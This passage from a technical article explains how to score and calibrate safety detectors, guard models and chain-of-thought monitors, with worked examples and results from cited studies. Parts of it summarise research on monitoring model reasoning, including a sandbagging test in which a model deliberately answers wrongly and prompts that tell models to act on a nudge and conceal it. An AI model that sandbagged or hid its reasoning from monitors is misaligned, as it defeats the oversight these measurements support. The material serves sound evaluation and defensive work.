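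balanced accuracy = (R + 1 − F) / 2.

The g-mean is the geometric mean of the same two rates, and researchers who study monitors of model reasoning use its square:

g-mean² = R × (1 − F).

F1 belongs to a family in which a parameter β gives more weight to recall. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and misses,

F_β = (1 + β²) TP / ((1 + β²) TP + β² FN + FP).

F1 has β = 1, and F2 is a common choice when misses are worse than false alarms. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the flag and the truth, each coded as 0 or 1. If q is the share of all cases that the detector flags,

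MCC = (R − F) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))).

The trade that a metric implies is the number of extra false alarms that would cancel out the gain from one extra catch. For F1, this number is (FP + P) / TP, or equivalently 2/F1 − 1, where P is the number of positives. The next table gives the value of each metric for a detector with 90% recall. The last two columns give the implied trade at an FPR of 1%.

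| Metric | Base rate 50%, FPR 1% | Base rate 0.01%, FPR 1% | Base rate 0.01%, FPR 0.1% | False alarms per extra catch, base rate 50% | False alarms per extra catch, base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.950 | 1 | 9,999 |
| g-mean² | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.899 | 1.1 | 11,000 |
| F1 | 0.942 | 0.018 | 0.151 | 1.1 | 112 |
| F2 | 0.916 | 0.043 | 0.302 | 4.5 | 116 |
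| MCC | 0.894 | 0.089 | 0.272 | 0.9 | 223 |

Cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% removes about 9,000 false alarms per million exchanges but raises balanced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Balanced accuracy gives one point of recall the same weight as one point of FPR. If one exchange in 10,000 is positive, this makes a miss as bad as 9,999 false alarms. That ratio might be right when a miss means help with a biological weapon, but teams that report balanced accuracy have rarely chosen it on purpose.

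F1 and MCC both rise sharply with the drop in false alarms, but the trade-off they imply between catches and false alarms depends on the detector. One extra catch offsets 112 false alarms in F1 at an FPR of 1%, but only 12 at 0.1%. Each additional false alarm therefore lowers F1 less for the worse detector. Choosing F2 to favour recall has almost no effect at this base rate, because the 9,999 false alarms far outweigh the ten misses even after β² multiplies them.

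These assumptions can lead to a bad choice. Balanced accuracy and g-mean² rank detector D above detector E at any cost ratio, even when D is worse than using no detector. At the running example's base rate, F1, F2 and MCC rank E above D at any cost ratio, even when E's misses make its total cost twice that of D.

### The error weights in the Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues combined their cyber classifiers' error rates on several datasets into a weighted average. They chose a weight of 50 for the FPR on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate on attacks and 2 for the FPR on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Their reasons were that attacks are rare, that the classifier should almost never flag ordinary prompts, and that it is acceptable to occasionally flag a harmless prompt that resembles an attack.

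These weights apply to rates, so each one reflects both how bad an error is and how common that kind of request is. Since the validation data held only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, each threshold was chosen to minimise 50F + 5(1 − R), where F is the false-positive rate and R is recall. The ROC curve has a slope of 10 at the best threshold. The weights seem to favour avoiding false alarms, but if one request in 10,000 is an attack, they make a miss as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. If one in 1,000 is an attack, a miss is as bad as about 100.

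The low weight on harmless prompts that resemble attacks is also less lenient than it looks. If these prompts make up 1% of harmless traffic, a weight of 2 on them and 50 on ordinary prompts treats a false alarm on one of them as about four times as bad as a false alarm on an ordinary prompt. The two kinds of false alarm would count equally if these prompts made up about 4% of harmless traffic.

The test score uses the same weights on more datasets, including long prompts, and they largely decide the ranking of the 16 classifiers.

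| Classifier | FPR on long ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed | Published weighted error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6% | 2.04% | 1 |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 3% | 2.64% | 6 |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 88% | 3.53% | 9 |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.5% | 99% | 6.18% | 13 |
| Attention probe, with MultiMax added after training | 44% | 0% | 21.93% | 15 |

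The linear probe misses nearly every long attack but still ranks above a probe that catches all of them but flags 44% of harmless long prompts. This order makes sense for a classifier that runs on all traffic, since nobody could deploy the second probe at that threshold. But the linear probe isn't a usable defence for long prompts either, and readers can't tell that from its weighted error of 6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks first despite its high FPR on prompts that only resemble attacks (20% in multi-turn conversations), because those errors carry little weight.

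Anyone reusing the score should check how it was calculated. Applying the stated weights once to each published error rate gives about 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the published figure is 2.04%, so it must combine the datasets in some further way.

An appendix repeats the comparison with misses weighted 1 instead of 5. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this makes a miss as bad as 200 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from first to eighth, and two versions of the rolling attention probe take the top places. Flash makes the same errors in both comparisons because a prompted model has no threshold to adjust, but the probes get stricter thresholds. The rolling attention probe in the table above now flags 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it misses 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, and 70% of automated red-teaming attacks instead of 42%.

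Kramár and colleagues first used the weight of 1 but changed it because the miss rates were extremely high. They also tried a hard limit on the FPR and found it confusing, because the score jumped when a classifier crossed the limit. In an early automated search for new probe designs, they scored each design by the largest of several weighted error rates, so the score improved only when the largest of these fell. The researchers were open about these changes, which show how hard it is to choose weights before seeing their effects.

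### Scoring monitors of a model's reasoning

Researchers who study whether a model's chain of thought reveals its behaviour face a different problem, because they often can't label individual positives. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses cues like a remark, added to a medical question, that most of the doctor's colleagues believe the answer is A. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and decides whether the cue influenced the answer. If the model answers A, the cue may have caused that answer or the model may have chosen A anyway, and nobody can observe the same run both with and without the cue.

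OpenAI researchers proposed a version of g-mean² for this situation in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released code for it, together with many of the test sets. The evaluations run each problem repeatedly in a control arm without the cue and an intervention arm with it. Comparing the arms shows how often the cue changes the answer, but not in which runs.

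Say the model answers A in 20 of 100 control runs and in 50 of 100 intervention runs. Then the cue caused at least 30 of the 50 answers. If the monitor flags 24 of the 50, its observed recall is 48%. That is too harsh, because a perfect monitor would be right to stay silent on answers that the cue didn't cause. The minimal-criterion recall therefore divides by the share of answers that the cue must have caused:

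s = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, minimal-criterion recall = min(1, observed recall / s),

where p₁ and p₀ are the rates of the cued answer with and without the cue. Here s is 0.6 and the minimal-criterion recall is 80%.

Specificity comes from two groups of negatives, the intervention runs in which the model didn't give the cued answer and all the control runs. The metric takes the geometric mean of the two:

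g-mean² = minimal-criterion recall × √(specificity with the cue × specificity without it).

With specificities of 90% and 98%, the geometric mean is 0.94, so the example's score is 0.80 × 0.94 = 0.75. Pooling the two groups would let a monitor score well by being right on the easy control runs, and using the geometric mean limits this.

The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains why g-mean is better than F1 for measuring how well a model's reasoning reveals bad behaviour, independently of how often the model behaves badly. Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% FPR on two models. If one model misbehaves in 10% of runs and the other in 1%, F1 is 0.90 for the first and 0.62 for the second, so the better-behaved model would look harder to monitor. Because g-mean² ignores the base rate, it can't show whether a monitor is good enough for use. A monitor with 90% recall and 97% specificity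 has a g-mean² of 0.87, but a precision of only 0.3% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

Several formulas now go by the name g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) describes it as the plain product of recall and specificity, and other studies leave out the correction to recall or the control arm. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

#### Noise in the control and intervention arms

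The metric is meaningless for problems where the cue doesn't make the target answer more common, and Guan and colleagues exclude these. But with 30 runs per arm, a cue that has no effect can appear to have one by chance. When the monitor correctly flags nothing on such a problem, the metric counts that as a miss.

This happened in a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers. G-mean² appeared to fall during a reinforcement learning run, which could have meant that the model was learning to hide its intentions. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and many of its remaining errors were ordinary mistakes. They now use 60% of the runs to select problems where the cue has a clear effect, with an estimate of at least 1.96 standard errors, and the other 40% to calculate the score. Using the same runs for both would favour problems whose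 effect was overestimated by chance. Under this rule, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 of training, so the researchers no longer report a score there.

#### When recall and specificity move in opposite directions

A product can also hide large changes that offset each other. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models the same nudge in two forms. The implicit form was a casual aside, such as a remark that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices. The explicit form told the model to act on the nudge and conceal that it had. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the reasoning. The table shows three of the four tasks, with the observed detection rate in place of the minimal-criterion recall.

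| Task | Detection rate, implicit → explicit | Specificity with the nudge | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two options | 16% → 62% | 97% → 61% | 0.16 → 0.49 |
| Numeric ratings | 57% → 68% | 72% → 53% | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Hard multiple choice | 19% → 60% | 91% → 75% | 0.18 → 0.52 |

Detection rates rose by 46, 11 and 42 percentage points, but g-mean² rose by only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34. For ratings, the drop in specificity cancelled almost all of the gain. Poor judgement by the monitor doesn't fully explain that drop. Models that declined to follow the explicit instruction often still mentioned it in their reasoning, and the monitor was prompted to count this as influence. The negatives therefore differ in kind between the two forms, and a single score mixes that difference with the one the researchers wanted to measure.

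On the fourth task, writing code, almost every model run followed the explicit instruction, leaving only 15 negatives. The monitor flagged all 15, so g-mean² would have been zero despite a detection rate of 94%, and Duzan and Cooper Stickland sensibly reported no value for it.

#### An upper bound on recall

The minimal-criterion recall is also the most favourable reading of the data. In the medical example, it assumes that all 24 flags fell on the 30 answers that the cue caused. But 20 of the flags could have fallen on the other 20 answers, leaving only four correct detections out of 30, or 13%. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the true recall on answers caused by the cue lies between

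max(0, (observed recall + s − 1) / s) and min(1, observed recall / s).

The proof assumes that the two arms differ only in the intervention. The example's true recall could be anywhere from 13% to 80%, and its g-mean² anywhere from 0.13 to 0.75. More runs can't determine either value, because even exact values of p₁ and p₀ don't show which answers the cue caused.

Fu and colleagues trained three small models in three ways to be more open about what influenced them, and tested each with three monitors. They scored the models with recall multiplied by specificity in the intervention arm. Average scores rose in all 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor with the upper bound on recall, and in 26 with the lower bound, so the overall improvement looks fairly solid. On single tasks, the two bounds could give opposite results. For one model on logic questions with answer cues, training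 raised the score by 12 points with the upper bound and lowered it by 6 with the lower.

Test designers can narrow the range by choosing a target answer that the model rarely gives on its own. If the control rate in the example were 2% instead of 20%, the same observed recall of 48% would put the true recall between 46% and 50%.

### Net benefit

A clinic deciding whom to biopsy has the same problem as a team that sets a detector's threshold. In 2006 Vickers and Elkin proposed decision curve analysis, which measures a test by its net benefit:

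net benefit = πR − (1 − π)F × t/(1 − t).

Here t is the probability of disease at which acting and not acting are equally good. A doctor who would do up to 20 biopsies to find one cancer has a t of 5%. The factor t/(1 − t) equals c_alarm/c_miss, so net benefit is catches per case minus false alarms per case, with each false alarm counted as t/(1 − t) of a catch. Net benefit ranks detectors in the same order as expected cost, but its unit is easier to interpret. Doing nothing always scores zero, and a perfect detector scores π.

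In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should choose metrics based on the consequences of the decisions a classifier supports. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences, and AUROC was the most common at the third, which is about health. They object to accuracy because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which few real decisions justify.

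Their objection to AUROC builds on work by the statistician David Hand. If a detector's scores are correct probabilities, AUROC amounts to averaging its cost over many cost ratios, with weights that depend on the detector's own scores. AUROC therefore weights the cost ratios differently for two detectors with different score distributions, even though the harm of a miss doesn't depend on which detector missed it.

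Flores and colleagues sort decisions by whether each case can be decided on its own or all cases compete for a fixed number of places, and by whether the threshold is known in advance. Blocking answers at a known cost ratio is an independent decision, so net benefit is the right metric. A review team that reads exactly 1,000 exchanges a day has a fixed number of places. Every detector then raises 1,000 flags, and the one that flags the most unsafe exchanges is best at any cost ratio. The team can therefore compare detectors by precision or recall among the top 1,000, without estimating costs.

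### When nobody knows the costs

To compare detectors by expected cost, a team rarely needs to know exactly how many blocked homework questions equal one successful cyberattack. The usual objection to expected cost is that nobody can give that number, but choosing F1 or balanced accuracy instead sets one implicitly. The team can calculate the net benefit over a wide range of cost ratios and see where the ranking changes. For detectors D and E, the net benefit in catches per million exchanges is as follows.

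| False alarms as bad as one miss | Detector D | Detector E | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −910 | −40 | −99,890 |
| 100 | −10 | 50 | −9,899 |
| 300 | 57 | 57 | −3,233 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 59 | −900 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 60 | 0 |

If a miss is as bad as fewer than about 17 false alarms, using neither detector is best. E is best from 17 to 300, and D is best from 300 to about 99,000. Above that, flagging everything is better. The team therefore only has to decide whether a miss is worse than 300 false alarms, and people may agree on that even if they disagree about the exact ratio.

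The base rate can be as uncertain as the costs, and the same analysis covers both. The ranking of the detectors depends only on the product (1 − π)/π × c_alarm/c_miss, so a base rate ten times lower has almost the same effect as a cost ratio ten times lower. If unsafe exchanges were one in 100,000, D would overtake E at a cost ratio of about 3,000.

The Brier score, the mean squared error of a detector's probabilities, summarizes the whole range in one number. It equals the detector's average loss when every value of t from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A false alarm counts more than a miss in half of that range, and a miss counts more than about 1,000 false alarms in only 0.1% of it. Critics in medicine rejected the score because it gives weight to trade-offs no doctor would accept. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a plausible interval of t.

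Even within a plausible range of cost ratios, which detector has the lower average cost can depend on which error's cost is held fixed. Suppose the ratio could be anything from 100 to 1,000, weighted evenly on a log scale. Detector E has the lower average cost if the cost of a miss is fixed and the cost of a false alarm varies, while D does if the reverse is true. When two detectors' curves cross inside the plausible range, a team should report the ratio at which they cross and decide whether its own ratio is above or below it.

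## Checking whether scores can be read as probabilities

If a detector's scores are correct probabilities, the best threshold is t, the probability from the net benefit formula at which flagging and not flagging are equally good. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, t is about 0.1%. This threshold works only if about one in 1,000 cases with a score of 0.1% is unsafe. A detector is calibrated if, for every score s, a share s of the cases with that score is unsafe.

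### When calibration matters

A team also needs calibrated scores to combine detectors, so that a 0.9 from one means the same as a 0.9 from another, and to identify uncertain cases that should go to a more resource-intensive check. The mean of calibrated scores over all traffic equals the base rate, which is how often unsafe behaviour occurs. A team without calibrated scores can estimate this rate by correcting the flag rate for recall and FPR, as described earlier. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, makes this correction and resamples its annotated data so that the intervals include the uncertainty in recall and FPR.

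Ranking is enough for comparing detectors, for filling a fixed number of review places, and for setting a threshold that a chosen share of validation negatives exceeds. A strictly increasing rescaling of the scores preserves the ranking, so it doesn't change AUROC, AUPRC or recall at a fixed FPR, but it can ruin calibration. Suppose a calibrated detector gives nearly every exchange a score close to 0.0001, and someone replaces each score with its fourth root. The typical score becomes 0.1, and the number of unsafe exchanges per million estimated from the mean score rises from around 100 to around 100,000.

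Whether such a rescaling changes any decisions depends on how the team sets the threshold. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tested this on visually altered inputs. When the threshold was a quantile of the scores, rescaling changed no decisions in any of 88 combinations of model and data source. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the same rescaling cut the error rate among accepted inputs from 7.9% to 5.4% in one case.

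### Reliability diagrams, ECE, Brier score and log loss

A reliability diagram groups cases into bins by score, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and plots the share of positives in each bin against the bin's mean score. The points of a calibrated detector lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

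ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − s_b|,

where bin b has n_b of the N cases, a share o_b of positives and a mean score s_b.

Many papers on guard models use another version of ECE, which compares the model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. A score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe", so it goes in the same bin as a score of 0.9, which can hide errors. Suppose half the cases score 0.1 and none of them is unsafe, while the other half score 0.9 and 80% of them are unsafe. Both groups are off by 0.1, so the first version of ECE is 0.1. But the verdicts are right 90% of the time overall, which matches the confidence, so the second version is zero. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) calls the use of the confidence version for two-class problems "quite unfortunate".

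The Brier score and the log loss need no bins. With p for the score and y for the truth (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe), they are

Brier score = mean of (p − y)²

log loss = −mean of [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The Brier score and log loss are both lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the true probability. They differ most on confident errors. An unsafe case with a score of 0.001 adds 0.998 to the Brier sum and 6.9 to the log loss sum. If the score is one in a million, the Brier term is still about 1, but the log loss term rises to 13.8.

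The Brier score splits into three parts. If we group the cases by score, so that group k has n_k cases, score s_k and a share o_k of positives, and π is the base rate of the test set, then

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(s_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − π)² + π(1 − π).

The Brier score equals the calibration error minus the resolution plus the uncertainty. The resolution measures how far the detector separates groups with many positives from groups with few, and the uncertainty depends only on the base rate. For example, 900 cases might score 0.1, with 45 of them unsafe, and another 100 might score 0.6, with 55 of them unsafe. The calibration error is then 0.0025, the resolution 0.0225 and the uncertainty 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.07. A strictly increasing rescaling of the scores keeps the groups intact and changes only the calibration error, so even perfect recalibration would lower the Brier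 score only to 0.0675.

### ECE when positives are rare

A detector that gives every exchange in the running example a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it has zero resolution and detects nothing.

ECE can be zero even for a detector that ranks cases backwards. Suppose a detector gives 0.0002 to 500,000 harmless exchanges and 0 to everything else, including all 100 unsafe ones. Every score falls in the lowest bin, where the mean score and the share of positives are both 0.0001, so ECE is again zero. But the AUROC is 0.25, and the log loss is infinite. When most predictions fall in one bin, ECE does little more than compare the average score with the average label, as *TCE* (2023) explains. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) also warns that scores that are too high and too low can cancel within a bin.

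The Brier score ranks the constant detector below a perfect one, but the gap is tiny at this base rate, where the constant detector scores 0.0001 and the perfect one scores 0. Reporting 1 − Brier/(π(1 − π)) is clearer, because it gives the constant detector 0 and the perfect one 1.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves that in a set of N examples, m attacks with scores near zero can add at most m/N to ECE. All 100 unsafe exchanges in the running example could score zero and add only 0.0001. The paper also tests a Prompt Guard 2 model, one of Meta's detectors for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads). The model's ECE was 0.062 on a set of 60 harmful injections and 778 harmless documents, but 0.907 on the injections alone.

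The gap is a good warning about ECE, but the second figure measures missed attacks more than miscalibration. On attacks alone, ECE is the average of 1 − p, so the constant detector would get 0.9999 despite its perfect calibration. The per-class figures in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, call for the same caution. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, which mostly means that it flags too much. The model with the lowest overall ECE, OLMo-2-7B, also had the highest miss rate.

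Small test sets have the opposite problem, because chance alone moves points off the diagonal and ECE counts every deviation as an error. A perfectly calibrated detector whose scores for 200 cases are spread evenly across ten bins will have a measured ECE of around 7%. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) finds that this bias grows as calibration improves.

### Calibration among the high scores

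A common remedy is to use equal-count bins, which are made by sorting the cases by score and dividing them into groups of equal size. But with ten bins, each holds 100,000 of the million exchanges, so even if the top bin contains all 100 unsafe exchanges, only 0.1% of its cases are positive. The roughly 10,000 exchanges that a detector flags at an FPR of 1% would make up a tenth of that bin. In *Safety-Flag*, the models ranked in the same order with equal-count bins as with ordinary ones.

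Measuring calibration only among the scores that lead to action is more useful than measuring it across all scores. The simplest check is to compare the mean score of the flagged cases with their precision. If 0.9% of the flagged exchanges are unsafe, their mean score should be 0.9%. A finer check is to group the flagged cases by score and make the same comparison within each group.

The number of positives limits how fine the bins can be. If ten bins share the detector's 90 true alarms, each has about nine, and a count of nine is compatible with a true average anywhere from 4 to 17. The true share of positives in such a bin could therefore be half or twice what the team measures. Estimating that share to within 20% takes about 100 positives per bin, and to within 10% about 400. In a bin where 1% of cases are unsafe, reviewers would have to label about 10,000 cases to find 100 positives.

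### Correcting for a different base rate

Scores that are calibrated on one base rate are wrong on another, but a simple calculation corrects them. Let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be how common a score s is among positives and among negatives. Bayes' rule in odds form gives

odds(unsafe | s) = π/(1 − π) × f₁(s)/f₀(s).

The same equation holds on a calibration set with base rate π_cal. If f₁ and f₀ are the same in both places, dividing one equation by the other removes them:

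odds in use = odds on the calibration set × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [π_cal/(1 − π_cal)].

On balanced data the last factor is 1. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If one case in 10,000 is unsafe, the corrected odds are 99/9,999, or a probability of about 1%.

| Calibrated score on balanced data | Probability at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

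A team that considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms should therefore flag everything above 0.91 on the balanced scale.

Some guard models explicitly assume a balanced base rate. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how likely a text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe. The ratio of these two likelihoods is a direct estimate of f₁/f₀, which the model converts into a probability by assuming that both classes are equally common. Users can replace that assumption with their own base rate.

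The correction magnifies small errors at the top of the scale. Suppose the detector gives a score of 0.999, but the true share of positives at that score is 99% on balanced data. The corrected probability in use should be 1%, but correcting the score of 0.999 gives 9.1%. An error of 0.9 percentage points, too small to see on a reliability diagram, makes the corrected probability about nine times too high.

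The base rate must also be accurate, because an error in its odds changes the corrected odds by the same factor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, and its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release.

#### When the scores within a class change

The odds correction, like reweighting a test set, assumes that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) relies on this assumption to calculate precision at several base rates. New attacks and new traffic both break it.

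If a band of high scores contains 50% of the unsafe exchanges and 0.05% of the safe ones, the ratio f₁/f₀ is 1,000. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 9.1% of the exchanges in the band are then unsafe. That figure would fall to 1% if a new coding product brought in harmless requests that look suspicious, so that 0.5% of safe exchanges fell in the band. It would also fall to 1% if attackers changed their methods and only 5% of unsafe exchanges still scored that high. But in that case 95% of unsafe exchanges would have lower scores, up from 50%, so the old probabilities would be too high in the band and too low below it. Changing the base rate can't correct both errors, so the team needs fresh labels.

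### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration uses a labelled set to learn a function that turns raw scores into probabilities. The usual methods start from the log-odds of the score p, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert back to a probability with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

| Method | New score | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | none |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | none if a is positive |
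| Isotonic regression | a step function that never decreases | can create ties |

Temperature scaling has one parameter, T. Setting T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, which helps when a detector is overconfident. A score of 0.5 doesn't change whatever the value of T, so temperature scaling can't correct for a change in the base rate. Platt scaling can, because its offset b multiplies all the odds by the same factor. Moving from balanced data to a base rate of 1 in 10,000 requires lowering b by 9.2.

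Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the labels. It can't reverse the order of two cases, but it gives all cases on the same step the same score. As with QwQ-32B's stated confidence, ties among the top scores can reduce recall at a low FPR to zero. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) notes that isotonic regression overfits small calibration sets, while Platt scaling needs less data but is biased if the true curve isn't a sigmoid. With few positives, overfitting distorts the highest scores most. If the highest-scoring case in the calibration set is unsafe, isotonic regression assigns a probability of 1 to that score and any higher score.

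None of these methods helps a detector tell safe from unsafe cases. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors of prompt injection, temperature scaling roughly halved the ECE of two fine-tuned detectors. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detectors flagged 38% and 47% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, both before and after scaling. Platt scaling or a higher threshold could have reduced those rates, but would also have let through any attack that scored no higher than a harmless prompt that was no longer flagged.

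### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. They calculated ECE with 15 bins, using the confidence version of the formula. They also tried two ways to improve calibration. The first was temperature scaling, with T fitted on the 450 prompts of XSTest. The second was contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It gives the guard model a blank input and treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as a bias to remove. The table gives the average ECE for some of the models.

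| Guard model | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Before temperature scaling, WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, but both averages were above 10%. Temperature scaling reduced the error slightly in most cases, but increased it for MD-Judge, which wasn't overconfident to begin with.

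The temperature from XSTest transferred poorly to other data. It cut Llama Guard's ECE from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but changed it by three percentage points or less on every other prompt dataset. On WildGuardMix prompts, calibrating with just 100 examples from that dataset cut Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the XSTest temperature cut it only to 26.0%.

Contextual calibration multiplies the odds by a constant, as a base-rate correction does, but the constant comes from a blank input rather than from how common unsafe cases are. Batch calibration, another method in the study, derives the constant from the model's average prediction over the whole test set. This fails badly when nearly all the cases belong to one class. On SimpleSafetyTests, where all 100 prompts are unsafe, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9% because it treated correct "unsafe" verdicts as a bias.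 On real traffic, where almost everything is safe, it would treat correct "safe" verdicts as a bias and push scores up.

All of these figures come from data with far more positives than real traffic has. The lowest share of unsafe cases in the main datasets was about 13%, and two of the datasets had no safe cases.

#### Under attack

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard's ECE on these prompts was 69.3%, and WildGuard's was 34.9% even though its F1 was 92.8%. ECE was lower, between 12.1% and 30.8%, when the models judged the responses to the jailbreaks.

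The study describes guard models as overconfident, but overconfidence can't explain most of WildGuard's 34.9-point ECE. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate. If both published numbers are right, at least 21 points come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

ECE also varied widely with the model that wrote the responses. For WildGuard, it ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. But there were only 33 to 69 responses from each model, so some of the variation is chance.

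#### Newer guard models

Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models, including their own, on seven datasets. Average ECE ranged from 8.8% (LLaDA-Guard) to 25.8%. Qwen3Guard-8B ranked examples best, with the highest average AUPRC, but its ECE was 13.8%. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE (12.7% and 12.6%), but their log losses were 1.69 and 0.50. Llama Guard 4 must have made some extremely confident errors that barely affected its ECE.

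Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 13.9% for Llama Guard 3 on XSTest prompts, while Lek and colleagues report 7.7%. ECE values from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the names of the model and dataset match.

Training can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text, which cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on one benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of at least 23%.

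*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection detectors on 47,611 examples, 88% of them attacks. The detectors included Jev, which its developer trained to output calibrated probabilities, and GPT-5.5, which the researchers prompted to state a probability.

| Detector | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Attacks missed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
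| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.757 | 0.821 | 0.817 | 5.06 | 93% |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.757 | 0.571 | 0.439 | 1.10 | 93% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 0.541 | 0.440 | 1.43 | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 0.221 | 0.163 | 0.66 | 17% |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.897 | 0.269 | 0.165 | 0.55 | 17% |

Temperature scaling greatly improved Prompt Guard 2's calibration, but the model caught no additional attacks. For GPT-5.5, ECE and log loss moved in opposite directions after scaling, so whether scaling helped depends on the metric.

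A program that gave every input a score of 0.88 would beat all five rows on ECE, Brier score (0.10) and log loss (0.36). Much of the measured miscalibration may therefore come from the unusual share of attacks in the test set. The attacks Jev missed had an average score of 0.16. If Jev's probabilities were correct for traffic with 10% attacks, the odds correction would turn 0.16 into about 0.93 on this test set. Lan and colleagues used Jev's scores without this correction and caution that their calibration results apply only to this mixture.

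### Passing uncertain cases to a second check

Good calibration makes it easier to decide which cases need a more thorough check. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents a guard model for text and images with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. When the model referred the half of the cases it was least confident about for further checking, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. The study also tested a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict. That model gave 99.8% of cases a score of 0 or 1, which leaves almost no uncertain cases to refer.

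Another approach is to train a second model to estimate whether the guard model's verdict is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such estimators on datasets they had not seen in training. Their AUROC was high, but the best ECE was 0.206. A team could still use the estimates to decide which verdicts to check first, but not to work out how many errors would remain. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) had more success with labelled examples of the policy the guard model had to enforce. Reversing verdicts that were probably wrong caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content the guard models had missed.

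Lan and colleagues sent the inputs whose detector scores were closest to 0.5 to GPT-5.5 for a final decision. To cut missed attacks to 1%, they had to send more than 91% of all inputs, whichever detector made the first pass. The combined system then blocked over 40% of harmless inputs, partly because they had set GPT-5.5's threshold so low that it flagged nearly everything. Temperature scaling made no difference, since it doesn't change which scores are closest to 0.5.

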